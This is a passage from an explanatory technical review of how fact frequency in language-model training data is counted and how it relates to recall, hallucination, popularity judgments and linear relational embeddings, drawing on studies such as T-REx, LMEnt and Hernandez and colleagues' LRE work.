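Merullo and colleagues compared these counts for the final OLMo checkpoint with WIMBD's. The correlation was 0.99 and the slope of the best-fitting line was 0.94, so a pair with 1,000 shared documents has about 940 shared training sequences. They attribute the difference to long documents, in which two names can be too far apart to be in the same sequence.

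Other effects can raise Batch Search's count relative to WIMBD's. A book about New York State may mention both the state and Buffalo in fifty different sequences, which WIMBD counts as one document and Batch Search counts as fifty co-occurrences. Batch Search can also count two names that appear together only because a sequence joins the end of one document to the start of another. The slope of 0.94 reflects the combined effect of all these differences, and a collection of books might give a different slope.

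Still, the result is reassuring for GPT-J, for which only document counts are available. They are a good substitute for sequence counts, at least for names like these. The agreement doesn't show that either count handles ambiguous names correctly, because both tools match strings and would count a mention of the football team as a mention of the city.

### Does a co-occurrence state the fact?

Nearly all studies of fact frequency count a sequence that contains both "France" and "Paris" as an appearance of the fact that Paris is the capital, even if the sequence doesn't state it. They count the pair because a fact can be worded in many ways. Relation extraction, the task of turning text into fact triples, often uses the same shortcut, called distant supervision. It assumes that if a database lists a relation between two things, a sentence naming both probably expresses that relation.

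Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues tested this assumption in *T-REx* (2018), which Merullo and colleagues cite as support for counting pairs. *T-REx* used several automatic rules to match Wikipedia introductions with Wikidata triples. At least five people checked each match in a set of 2,600 and marked it as true only if the text explicitly stated the fact. "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" contains both Dublin and Ireland, but it does not say that Dublin is the capital, so matching it with that fact counts as false.

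The rule closest to counting pairs accepts any two entities that appear in the same sentence and have a relation in Wikidata. Overall, 88% of its matches were true. The figure varies enormously between relations:

| Relation | Share of matches in which the text states the fact |
|---|---|
| member of sports team | 100% |
| located in | 95% |
| country of citizenship | 91% |
| educated at | 88% |
| spouse | 75% |
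| capital | 40% |
| shares border with | 14% |

A sentence that names a player and a team is nearly always about the player being on that team. Neighbouring countries appear together for many reasons besides sharing a border, such as wars, trade and lists of countries. Sentences that name a country and its capital, the standard example in this field, are among the least likely to be about the city being the capital.

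*T-REx* also reports a figure of 97.8%, but for a different rule, which pairs the subject of an article with the other entities in its text, whether or not a sentence names the subject. This rule works because a Wikipedia introduction is mostly about one thing, so it would not work on ordinary web pages.

Even the 88% is hard to apply to training data. Elsahar and colleagues looked at single sentences from Wikipedia introductions, with entities identified by software. Merullo and colleagues searched for strings in much longer stretches of mostly web text, where two names can more easily appear together by chance. The share of co-occurrences that state the fact is therefore probably lower in such text, though nobody appears to have measured it for Dolma or the Pile.

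This matters less for comparisons within one relation than for comparisons between relations. If 40% of the sentences about every capital stated the fact, the order of the countries would stay the same, though the share is probably lower for France because people write about Paris for so many other reasons. Between relations, if the *T-REx* shares held in training data, 1,000 co-occurrences would mean 1,000 statements of a player's team but only 140 statements that two countries share a border. Merullo and colleagues compare whole relations, so this problem could affect their results.

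One remedy is to also require a word for the relation, such as "capital" in the same sentence as "France" and "Paris". In *T-REx*, this raised the share of true matches to 95.7% overall and to 100% for capitals, but cut the number of matches from 11.1 million to 1.2 million. Some of the lost matches must be true, because a sentence like "Swift was born in Dublin" may state a birthplace without using any of the words listed for the relation.

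What counts as a co-occurrence is less clear for common-sense knowledge. Merullo and colleagues tried eight common-sense relations separately and warned against treating them like the factual ones. One pairs "researching history" with "historian", but a model can learn what historians do from thousands of texts that never contain the phrase "researching history". The colour of a coconut's shell is a better case, since a text that gives the colour will probably contain both "coconut" and "brown". Merullo and colleagues left out stereotypes altogether. Language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" as "France" leads to "Paris".

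Some co-occurrences come from sentences that deny the fact the count is supposed to represent. For example, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" adds one to the count for Sydney and Australia.

### Raw counts, rates and logarithms

Frequencies in text vary over a huge range. In the Pile, Merullo and colleagues counted 48 occurrences of "Caroline Bright", the name of the actor Will Smith's mother, and 3,582,602 of "Australia". With raw counts, a few names like "Australia" would dominate any correlation. Researchers therefore often use the logarithm of the count, which treats an increase from 10 to 100 the same as an increase from 100,000 to a million.

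Zero has no logarithm, so researchers must add a small number to each count before taking logs. Jia and colleagues add 0.001. This makes the step from no occurrences to one as large as the step from one to a thousand, which gives a single stray match a lot of influence. Adding 1 makes the first step much smaller. Neither choice is wrong, but they can lead to different results when many facts are rare.

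The choice of average matters too. Suppose a relation has three pairs that co-occur 10, 100 and 100,000 times. Their ordinary mean is 33,370, which is not close to any of them. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 464. A claim that some structure forms above a certain average count means little unless the type of average is specified.

A rate divides the count by something else, such as the amount of text. A pair that has co-occurred 1,000 times after 41 billion tokens has a rate of about 24 per billion tokens. If it took 2 trillion tokens to reach 1,000, the rate is 0.5 per billion. The raw count is the better measure if learning a fact takes a certain number of examples, and the rate is better if all the other text interferes with learning it. Anyone comparing two models with different amounts of training has to choose between the two measures.

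Another kind of rate divides by the frequency of one of the terms:

$$P(x \mid d) \approx \frac{C(d, x)}{C(d)}$$

Here $C(d)$ is how often a term $d$ occurs and $C(d,x)$ is how often it occurs near $x$. Jia and colleagues used these counts to answer medical exam questions. For every possible diagnosis $d$, they estimated how often each of the patient's symptoms $x$ accompanies it, multiplied the estimates together and accounted for the diagnosis's overall frequency. Without dividing by $C(d)$, a widely discussed disease would get a high score for almost any symptom because it appears so often.

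On 719 questions with five options each, counts from Dolma gave the right diagnosis 46.7% of the time, compared with 44.1% for OLMo Instruct 7B, a model trained on Dolma. So even crude counts with a 1,000-token window contain a lot of usable medical information. But the model doesn't seem to be doing the same calculation, because the counts and the model were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

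*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) compares single, joint, logarithmic and conditional frequencies for Olmo 3.

### Published text and text seen in training

All these counts also depend on which text they cover. The published text can differ from the text the model was trained on, as with the Pile and Dolma 3. For example, LMEnt's models were trained for one, two, four or six passes over the same 3.6 billion tokens, so a sentence that occurs once in the corpus appeared one to six times in training, depending on the model.

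Duplicates belong in the exposure count because every copy passed through training, but it helps to know the number of distinct documents too. Seven copies of one page may well have a different effect from seven pages by different writers. Duplicates can also make up a large share of a count. Elazar and colleagues found a notice about registering to log in repeated 1,790,064 times in OSCAR, a corpus of web text. If a restaurant chain's footer names Buffalo on every page, the city's count can rise by thousands without the model learning anything new about it.

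Later stages of training add more text. Gottesman and colleagues list this as a limitation of LMEnt, which covers only pretraining. For Olmo 3, Rohweder and colleagues add up the counts from three training mixes. The sum is closer to the finished model's total exposure, but it counts a document from the last few billion tokens the same as one from the beginning.

### Stand-ins for counts

When a corpus is private or hard to search, researchers use a substitute for counts, often the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Page views are free, available for millions of entities, and unaffected by ambiguous names, since a city and a team that share a name have separate pages.

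However, page views measure how often people read about an entity, not how often they wrote about it. Traffic to the Buffalo Bills' page presumably jumps during the playoffs, but that doesn't change a corpus collected years earlier. Page views are also counted for one entity at a time, so they can show that Buffalo and New York are both well known, but not how often people mention them together.

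Gottesman and colleagues compared page views with counts from their labels, using PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of training sequences that mention both the subject and the answer tracked their largest model's accuracy best, ahead of page views and of counts for either entity alone. The same Wikipedia count also tracked accuracy best for OLMo 2, Pythia and SmolLM2. Those models trained on far more than Wikipedia, so the count only approximates how often the pair appeared in their training data. It apparently works better than page views because it measures how often the subject and answer appear together.

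Researchers can also substitute a similar corpus for a private one. For LLaMA 65B, Jia and colleagues used RedPajama because it follows the published recipe for LLaMA's training data. This is reasonable for common medical terms but much riskier for a fact that appears on a handful of pages, because those pages may be in one corpus and missing from the other.

Some researchers estimate a word's frequency from the model itself. Rohweder and colleagues, for example, average the probability a model assigns to an answer token after ten short, generic openings. This can be a useful check, but it measures the model's tendency to produce the word, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the training data shaped the model.

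### What a study should report about its counts

Most of these choices take only a line or two to write down, and without them another researcher can't reproduce the numbers:

- **The search terms.** This means every string, with its aliases, spacings and capitalisations, or the annotation software and its confidence threshold. Gottesman and colleagues, for instance, accept an entity link or a coreference label from a score of 0.6.
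- **The unit.** For pairs, a study should give the size of the window and say whether several matches in the same window count once or more than once.
- **The arithmetic.** It should be clear whether the figures are raw counts, rates or logarithms, what the researchers did with zeros, and how they averaged over pairs.
- **The text.** A study needs to name the version of the corpus, the checkpoint at which counting stopped and any later stages it includes, and say how it treated repeated documents.
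- **The estimates.** A table should mark any counts that infini-gram estimated from a sample.

It would also help if researchers read a random sample of matches, perhaps 100 per relation, and reported how many refer to the right entity and how many state the fact. The *T-REx* figures range from 14% to 100%, so one average for all relations isn't enough.

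## Do models recall facts better when the facts appeared more often?

Models recall common facts much better than rare ones in nearly every study that has compared the two. The pattern holds for trivia questions, Wikipedia facts and scholarly references, and for models from 170 million parameters to more than a trillion. The reason is less clear, because rare facts differ from common ones in more than how often they appear.

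### The first studies

One early study looked at arithmetic. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the whole numbers in the Pile and then gave GPT-J 5,000 multiplication problems, such as 24 times 18. A model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well with 24 and 23, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points. To summarise such differences, they defined a performance gap:

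$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

Here the two groups contain the problems whose first number is among the most or least frequent in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 35.9% of the multiplications, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups was 77.6 points. It solved 88.2% of the additions, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

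Some of this gap probably arises because the small and round numbers that are common in writing are also easier to multiply, not because the model saw them more often in training. When Razeghi and colleagues asked GPT-J to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, it got nearly everything right when given eight examples, and frequency hardly mattered.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of training text, including the Pile and ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM models. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about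 ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the count.

The counts are noisy. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also dropped every question with a count of zero, assuming that the program had made a mistake, so their results don't cover facts that never appeared in the training data.

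Models might do worse on rare facts because questions about them are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked how well people answered the questions in a second set, and people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their success shows that the questions made sense, not that the answers are equally easy to remember. Kandpal and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by removing documents and retraining a model.

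*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions built from fact triples in Wikidata, and used page views to measure popularity. It found that models can answer reliably from memory only when the subject is popular, and proposed deciding for each question whether the model should look up documents first. In results that Gottesman and colleagues collected for PopQA, Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model gets only 8.7% of all the questions right, but 67% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia.

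### Which count, and how large a model?

A fact has at least three counts: one for the subject, one for the answer and one for the pair. Accuracy rises with all three, partly because famous people and places appear in many documents of every kind. Kandpal and colleagues separated the counts by looking only at questions whose subject and answer occur together in fewer than five documents. Among these, the counts for the subject alone and the answer alone no longer correlated with accuracy. Training data may contain "Florence" a million times, for example, but never near "Dante". Similarly, Gottesman and colleagues found that pair counts predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views or single counts did.

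Whether larger models help with rare facts depends on how much larger they are. Gottesman and colleagues trained their LMEnt models in three sizes on the same text, so the models differ only in size. Going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 training sequences, but did little for other facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared BLOOM models over a much wider range, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of size. The rise was so slow that, by their extrapolation, a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

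That figure applies only if nothing but model size changes. In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 13.9% of PopQA questions correctly, about five points more than the larger Pythia model. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on about 4 trillion tokens, thirteen times as many as Pythia, and more text means more appearances of most facts, including rare ones. Still, the gain was small for that much extra text, and the two models differ in other ways too.

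### Learning and forgetting during training

Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps, or about every 650 million tokens. For each interval between tests, they counted the training sequences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, then checked which facts the model had gained or lost.

The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. Across all intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared only one to ten times. The model may have forgotten fewer rare facts partly because it knew few of them to begin with. Some facts may also be close to the threshold for a correct answer, so that small changes in the weights switch the answer between right and wrong. Even so, the result is some evidence against the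 idea that a model reliably retains a fact once it has appeared often enough in training.

The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though the weight updates were smallest by then. Learning also peaked at different times for different relations, between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion. A single total per fact doesn't show these differences in timing.

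Two facts with the same count can also differ in how the text refers to their subjects and answers. LMEnt counts "Donald Trump", "the 47th president" and "he" as mentions, but only the first is an explicit name. Gottesman and colleagues calculated the share of a fact's appearances in which both subject and answer were explicitly named. For facts that appeared more than ten times, this share was slightly higher among the questions the model answered correctly, and the difference was clearest above 1,000 appearances. For the rarest facts there was no difference, because nearly all of their mentions were explicit.

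This comparison can't show whether explicit names make a fact easier to learn, though it's plausible that they do. A passage that names both Josh Allen and the Buffalo Bills in full is also more likely to be about their connection than one that mentions "he" and "the team" in passing. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing implicit mentions with names and retraining, which would test the idea properly.

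### Overriding a fact in the prompt

Frequency also affects how easily a false statement in the prompt overrides a fact the model has learned. Gottesman and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted the override as successful if the model continued with "Rome". They tested only facts that the model had answered correctly at one or more checkpoints.

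After 10,000 training steps, the model gave the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on how common the pairs of names were. After about one pass through the corpus, facts had become much harder to override when the subject and the true answer often appeared together. Facts with weaker associations also became harder to override at first, then easier midway through training, and harder again at the end.

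Unexpectedly, a false answer such as "Rome" was easier to plant when it had rarely appeared near the subject, such as "France", in the training data. Facts were also easier to override if the model had switched between right and wrong answers on them during training, so a record of these switches gives some idea of how stable a fact is.

### A formula for recalling references

For most larger models, researchers can only estimate frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service checked the references against databases, and another language model judged whether they were relevant. The product of the two scores gives a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models from four families, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

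$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of publications that mention the topic in their title or abstract. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so extra parameters or publications help most when a model is getting about half the details right.

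For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a quality of 0.58 on climate change, which has 1.2 million publications, and 0.15 on rural school dropout, which has 32. According to its coefficients, a model ten times as large does equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many publications. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for the other 18.

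Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with superposition, the idea that a model stores facts in overlapping directions because it has to represent far more facts than its hidden states have dimensions. Recalling one fact therefore picks up some interference from others. A larger model has more room and so less interference, while a fact that appeared often has a stronger signal. Recall then depends on the ratio of signal to interference. Smith and colleagues did not examine any hidden states, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

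The main weakness is that $S$ counts publications in a catalogue, not appearances in training text. It also reflects how many papers there are to choose from. A model asked about climate change can list ten famous papers out of more than a million, while for rural school dropout it needs ten of the 32 that exist. Some of the difference in quality would therefore remain even if every paper had appeared equally often in the training data.

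Citation counts give a closer estimate of how often an individual paper appeared in the training data, since a much-cited paper appears in many reference lists. Larger models recalled more obscure work. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The smallest models could recall very few works. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

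*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) compared 100 references to computer science papers generated by GPT-4.1 with the real records. Of these, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, the similarity between the model's version and the true record had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers. Above about 1,200 citations, it reproduced most records almost word for word. A study that scores each reference only as right or wrong would miss this gradual improvement.

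### Stored but not produced

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in OLMo 2. They had another language model write four-option multiple-choice questions about very common entities and about entities whose names occur exactly once in the corpus. They trained small classifiers to judge from OLMo 2's hidden states whether an answer was correct. If a classifier finds the right answer where the model fails, the hidden states must contain useful information that the model doesn't use.

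For entities seen once, the main comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model is 84% against 54%, but these figures are not on the same scale. The 84% is the average probability that a classifier gave to correct answers, so a classifier that accepted everything would score 100%. The 54% is how often the model chose correctly from four options. Ye and colleagues recognise the problem and compare rankings instead, but a ranking of different kinds of quantities is hard to interpret.

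Another of their classifiers allows a fairer comparison. It rates all four options and chooses the highest:

| Model size | Model, common entities | Model, entities seen once | Classifier, common entities | Classifier, entities seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 90.8% | 75.7% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 91.3% | 77.5% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 93.0% | 79.4% |

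For entities seen once, the classifier beats the smallest model by 22 points and the largest by 11. For common entities, the gap is at most about 4 points. This suggests that models store some rare facts without producing them reliably, and that larger models produce more of what they store.

The true difference is probably smaller. The model's score averages eleven attempts, ten of them with random sampling, which lowers accuracy when the model is unsure, while the classifier always gives its best guess. The classifier can also pick up on what a correct answer tends to look like. The smallest model's classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, on one set of questions about events after OLMo 2's release, which the model can't have stored.

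Adding five example questions to the prompt raised the smallest model's own accuracy on entities seen once from 54% to 63%. The examples don't contain the answers, so the model had more information than its first score suggested. But even the classifiers do about 14 points worse on these entities than on common ones, so frequency seems to affect what a model stores as well as what it can produce.

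### Popularity judgments in Olmo 3

Models also learn how well known things are. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared Olmo 3's popularity judgments with exact counts from its training data. They built their own infini-gram index of that data, including the later training stages. The index covers 7.4 trillion tokens by their count and took seven days to build on 16 machines.

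From Wikidata, they sampled 5,000 people and the same number of places, organisations, artworks and products. They counted names and unambiguous aliases, then kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent of each type. They asked two models to rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and separately to choose the more popular of two entities. The choices were combined into a ranking. The table gives rank correlations with exposure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

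| Measure compared with exposure | All entities | Least frequent | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, ratings | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, choices between two | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, ratings | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, choices between two | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because Mozafari and colleagues included only very common and very rare names, which almost any sensible measure would separate. Within each group the correlations are much weaker, though the models' choices still follow exposure more closely than page views do.

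Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments match exposure more closely than they match Wikipedia popularity. Testing this would require a correlation between the judgments and page views, but all their correlations are with exposure. The study also doesn't measure recall, and a model can rate a singer as obscure and still correctly recall where she was born.

Lucky guesses may also account for some apparent recall when the answers to common questions are common names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the probability models give to a name when no question is asked rises with the name's page views, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 over 22 models. A model that doesn't know an answer is therefore more likely to guess a popular name, and it will sometimes be right.

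### A null result with Olmo 3

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with frequency. The experiment used 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with twelve questions about each. It also used ten fictitious versions of every text, which replaced names, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the structure and reasoning the same. The prompt included the text in both cases, so the model could answer without recalling anything.

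A 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, trained to reason before answering, got 80.9% of the questions right with the real texts and 75.6% with the fictitious ones. If familiarity caused this drop, it might be larger for texts with very common names. Tighidet and colleagues averaged the infini-gram counts of the replaced names in each text and compared the logarithm of this average with the drop in accuracy. The correlation was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03).

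This result doesn't contradict the studies of recall, because it measures how much a model loses when a text it is reading no longer contains familiar names, rather than recall itself. The topics were also all famous, so the comparison leaves out rare topics, where differences in recall are greatest. The average depends largely on the most common name in each text. Still, the narrow interval makes a strong positive relationship with this average unlikely.

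When a fictitious text changed the answer to a question and this model got it wrong, it gave the original, real answer only about 1% of the time, so simple recall of the real fact explains very few of the errors. This is compatible with Gottesman and colleagues' finding that common facts resist a false statement in the prompt, because they kept "France" and changed only the capital. Tighidet and colleagues usually replaced the subject as well, which left no familiar fact to override. In most models, accuracy was lowest when Tighidet and colleagues replaced 50% to 80% of the names and numbers, and it recovered slightly when they replaced all of them.

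### Facts seen once and hallucination

The frequency of a model's hallucinations (false statements it produces as if they were true) is mathematically linked to the number of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The link applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other information.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Remove one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, so that the remaining text no longer gives the birthday. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new:

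$$\text{probability of an unseen fact} \approx \frac{\text{number of facts seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of statements}}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. If someone asks a model for birthdays in the same proportions, about 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthday it has never seen. A model that always answers must guess these dates, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong.

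*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a version of this for arbitrary facts. The share of facts seen only once in training is an approximate lower limit on the error rate, with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the training algorithm. Training examples that answer "I don't know" don't count towards this share. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the argument, with a similar limit for models whose probabilities match how often things are true, even if the training data contain no errors.

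Even so, a model can get a fact right after seeing it only once. In the birthday example, a model with a perfect memory would answer correctly for all 200 people. Its errors would be about people missing from the corpus, and the 200 are only a way to estimate how many such people to expect.

The argument therefore explains very little of the relationship between frequency and recall. BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled between ten and 10,000 relevant documents, a range in which nearly every fact had appeared several times in training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Yet GPT-4.1 made mistakes in references to papers with hundreds of citations. These errors must come from how models learn and store facts, for example through interference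 or forgetting.

Models don't sharply distinguish facts that were rare in their training data from facts that were absent from it. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on invented concepts, found that they respond to these much as they do to real but rare ones.

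## How often must a subject and object appear together before a linear representation forms?

In three models, a linear representation forms once a relation's subjects and objects have appeared together about 1,000 to 4,500 times on average. Merullo and colleagues estimated this range by fitting linear maps, called LREs, to 25 relations and comparing the quality of each map with how often the relation's subjects and objects co-occurred in training. The method comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). The meaning of the thresholds depends on how researchers build and score these maps.

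### From Miles Davis to the trumpet

Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should continue with "trumpet". To study how it does this, Hernandez and colleagues look at two hidden states. One is $s$, the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer. Earlier layers have added facts about the musician to it, such as his instrument and his birthplace (Alton, Illinois). The other is $o$, the hidden state of "the" at the last layer, from which the model produces the next token.

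Everything the model does between the two is a function $F$:

$$o = F(s, c)$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the prompt, which specifies that the question is about an instrument and not a birthplace. $F$ runs through many layers and isn't linear, but any smooth function has a linear approximation near a chosen point. For a function of one variable, this first-order Taylor approximation is $f(x) \approx f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0)$. For example, near $x_0 = 3$ the function $x^2$ is approximately $9 + 6(x - 3)$. At 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

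For vectors, the Jacobian replaces the derivative. It is a matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so its Jacobian has almost 17 million entries. If $s_0$ is the hidden state for Miles Davis and $W$ is the Jacobian at that point, then

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0, c) - W s_0$$

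This has the form of an LRE. It is exact for Miles Davis but may not work for anyone else. For Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, the approximation starts from the output for Miles Davis, "trumpet", and adds a correction for the difference between the two musicians' hidden states. The result is "guitar" only if $F$ is close to linear across the range of musicians, the hypothesis that Hernandez and colleagues set out to test.

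One musician's Jacobian may be unusual, so they average over eight examples:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\bigr)$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian for the $i$-th subject. The prompt for each subject also contains the other seven examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument. For most relations, the results stopped improving much after about five examples.

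Both $W$ and $b$ come from the model's own computation rather than from training, so eight examples are enough. Each example provides a complete Jacobian matrix. An ordinary linear regression on the same examples is fitted to only eight pairs of vectors, and it reproduced the model's answers less often than the LRE did.

### Why the map needs a scaling factor

The averaged Jacobian underestimates how much $F$ changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues followed $F$ along the straight line between two subjects' hidden states and compared the actual change with the change predicted by $W$. The actual change was about 2.5 times as large as predicted for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as large for countries and their capitals. $F$ must therefore be steeper between subjects than at the subjects themselves, where the Jacobian is measured.

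They correct for this by multiplying $W$ by a constant $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Its effect is easier to see in a version by Rohweder and colleagues, who adjust $b$ along with $\beta$ so that the map becomes

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(F(s_i, c_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\bigr)$$

The term $F(s_i, c_i)$ is the same for every musician, and only the term with $\beta$ depends on $s$. If $\beta$ is too small, the constant part dominates and the map gives nearly the same instrument for everyone.

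Hernandez and colleagues chose one value of $\beta$ per model, 2.25 for GPT-J. The map's average agreement with the model was 43% without scaling ($\beta = 1$), 59% at 2.25 and 52% at 5. Agreement was still 17% at $\beta = 0$, where the map ignores the subject, because one answer is often right for many subjects. Merullo and colleagues chose a separate $\beta$ for each relation, so that no relation would do badly just because its best value was unusual.

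### Faithfulness and the causality score

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same most probable next token. It measures agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so if the model wrongly answers "piano" for a trumpeter, a faithful map does too. The comparison covers only the first token of the answer. This makes it a weak test for a relation like a person's university, where many answers begin with "University".

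The causality score uses the map in reverse. Suppose the model gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis (hidden states $s$ and $o$) and "guitar" for Cat Stevens ($s'$ and $o'$). If the map is accurate, the difference between the two answers is $W$ times the difference between the two musicians, apart from the scaling. Inverting $W$ then gives the change that should turn one musician into the other:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

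The researcher adds $\Delta s$ to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" and runs the model's remaining layers. Hernandez and colleagues count the edit as a success if the most probable next token is now "guitar". In one of their examples, GPT-J continued the prompt with "guitar live with his band" after the edit.

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts $W$ only along the directions where it has a strong effect. Some changes to $s$ barely affect $o$, and if $W$ shrinks a change to a thousandth of its size, a full inverse multiplies it by a thousand, along with any noise. Keeping only 68 of the 4,096 directions gave the best results for capitals.

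Faithfulness alone can't show that the model uses the information the map extracts. The hidden state of "Miles Davis" might encode his instrument in a linear form that later layers don't use. A successful edit is better evidence, because an edit can succeed only if it changes what later layers compute.

Merullo and colleagues also preferred the causality score because faithfulness can be misleading early in training, when a model often predicts the same token for many different subjects. If a checkpoint outputs "guitar" for every musician, a map that always outputs "guitar" has a faithfulness of 100%, even though neither the map nor the model distinguishes between musicians. The map would get a low causality score because it can't help change the model's answer to "trumpet".

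Their version of the score seems more lenient than the original. For a later experiment, they add a "hard" version that requires the intended answer to become the most probable one, as Hernandez and colleagues did. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Some relations have a good map and others don't

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, with more than 10,000 examples in total. They used GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B, and scored the maps only on examples that the model itself got right. For GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. Rohweder and colleagues later found a similar spread in Olmo 3 7B:

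| Relation | GPT-J, faithfulness | GPT-J, causality score | Olmo 3 7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| country – largest city | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| country – capital | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| athlete – sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| country – currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| star – constellation | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| company – headquarters | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| person – mother | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| company – CEO | 6% | 31% | 5% |

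GPT-J's low scores cover only facts that it recalled, so missing knowledge can't explain them. In one test, GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

For nearly every relation, the causality score is higher than faithfulness. An edit needs only the right direction of change, whereas a faithful map must also have the right starting point and scale. Stars and constellations are one of only two exceptions among the GPT-J results. (The figure of less than 30% for stars that Merullo and colleagues cite from this work matches the causality score, not faithfulness.)

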